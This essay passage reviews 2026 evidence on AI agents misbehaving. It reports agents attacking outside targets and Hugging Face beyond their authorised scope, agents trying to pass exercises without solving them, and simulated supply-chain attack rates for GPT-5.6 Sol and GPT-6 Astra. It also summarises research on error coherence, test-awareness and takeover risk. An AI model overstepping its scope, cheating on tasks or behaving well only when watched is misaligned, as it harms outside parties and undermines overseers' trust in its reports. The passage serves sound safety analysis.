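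AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that this made attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but said that the agents' initiative had surprised it. Willison has a point, since an agent told to hack with its filters off is not in a typical situation. But AISI had not asked for attacks on outsiders, and the great majority of runs under the same conditions went as intended.

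In September, AISI compared Sol with a pre-release version of Astra, this time entirely in simulation and again with OpenAI's filters off. It tested whether either model would, without being asked, carry out a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent.

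OpenAI's and AISI's results point in opposite directions:

| Measure | Who measured it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Serious flags on simulated programming work | OpenAI | – | About half as many as Sol |
| Completed an unrequested attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results could be accurate. Astra may have learned to respect boundaries in situations like those OpenAI trained and tested it on, but still cross them in others. OpenAI's tests may also have been easier to recognise as tests, or the version AISI used may have differed from the final one.

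How often a model completes attacks depends on its skill as well as its willingness. Suppose both models began an attack in 30 out of 100 runs. If Astra completed 29 of those attacks and Sol only 6, the results would look almost exactly like AISI's, even though the models were equally willing. AISI reports in its summary that Astra engaged in this kind of activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, which suggests that willingness increased too. The difference hardly matters to the people whose software is under attack, because a more skilled model with the same faults does more damage.

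OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised its predecessor, Astra, for staying within scope. The successor may have been worse at this, or OpenAI may have tested it more strictly after the events of the summer. The decision shows that the problem had not gone away as the models improved, and that the company was still able to withhold a model.

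### Blunders and purposes

The pattern of a model's mistakes might also change as it becomes more capable. Suppose two bookkeeping AIs each send 10% of payments to the wrong account. One always picks the same wrong account, so it looks as though it is pursuing a goal. The other picks a different wrong account each time and is just unreliable.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error models make. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far its typical answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another:

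error = bias² + variance

They define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its errors are pure scatter. For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, while a larger model has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 20. Total error is 100 for the small model and 30 for the larger one, but error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent because a larger share of the larger model's error is scatter.

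Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was only partly because hard questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

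The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, they improved faster at moving towards the right point than at doing so consistently.

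Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. That would be bad for anyone relying on an AI, but it would make a deliberate takeover less likely. Averaging ten separate answers cuts the variance to a tenth, so the larger model's variance in the example would fall from 20 to 2. An agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as payments can't be undone and averaged.

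The Hugging Face attack looks very different from an industrial accident, since hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for days. But Hägele and colleagues allow for such cases. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training had rewarded the wrong thing to any important degree. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Agents that put passing an exercise ahead of doing it properly are a plausible example.

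The attack, which the agents carried out skilfully for days, was also based on a mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises without solving them, but they didn't hand these in because they believed the scorer would read their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did this, so they could have got full marks without attacking Hugging Face. A more capable agent might have spotted the mistake and left Hugging Face alone, but it would still have cheated by handing in those answers.

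The models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025 and are much weaker than Sol or Astra. Nobody has published the same measurements for agents that work for days, where a steady purpose would do the most harm.

### How far these systems are from a superintelligence

To find out how ability affects behavior, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in ability and have the same chances to misbehave. Betley and colleagues came close to the reverse, keeping ability about the same and changing what the models were taught. Takemoto compared models of many sizes but measured their answers rather than their actions. Sol and Astra differ in both ability and training, so comparing them can't show which one causes a difference in behavior.

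Even a perfect experiment of this kind would test systems that people could stop. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. None had any prospect of lasting control. The AI in the payment-system example followed the rules until it was strong enough to take control, and nobody has tested a system that strong.

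Bad conduct in tests is more informative than good conduct, because an agent that behaves well may have good motives or may know that someone is watching. The second explanation becomes more plausible as models get better at recognising tests. An agent that breaks into a company to pass an exercise has shown that it will break a rule for a small reward, but this is only weak evidence that it wants to rule people.

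The trends are also hard to extend. Takemoto's measure gives its best score to a model that answers exactly as people do on average, so it can't show whether a machine has better moral judgement than people. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence would not be a language model, the record of Sol, Astra and Mythos 5 comes from a different kind of machine.
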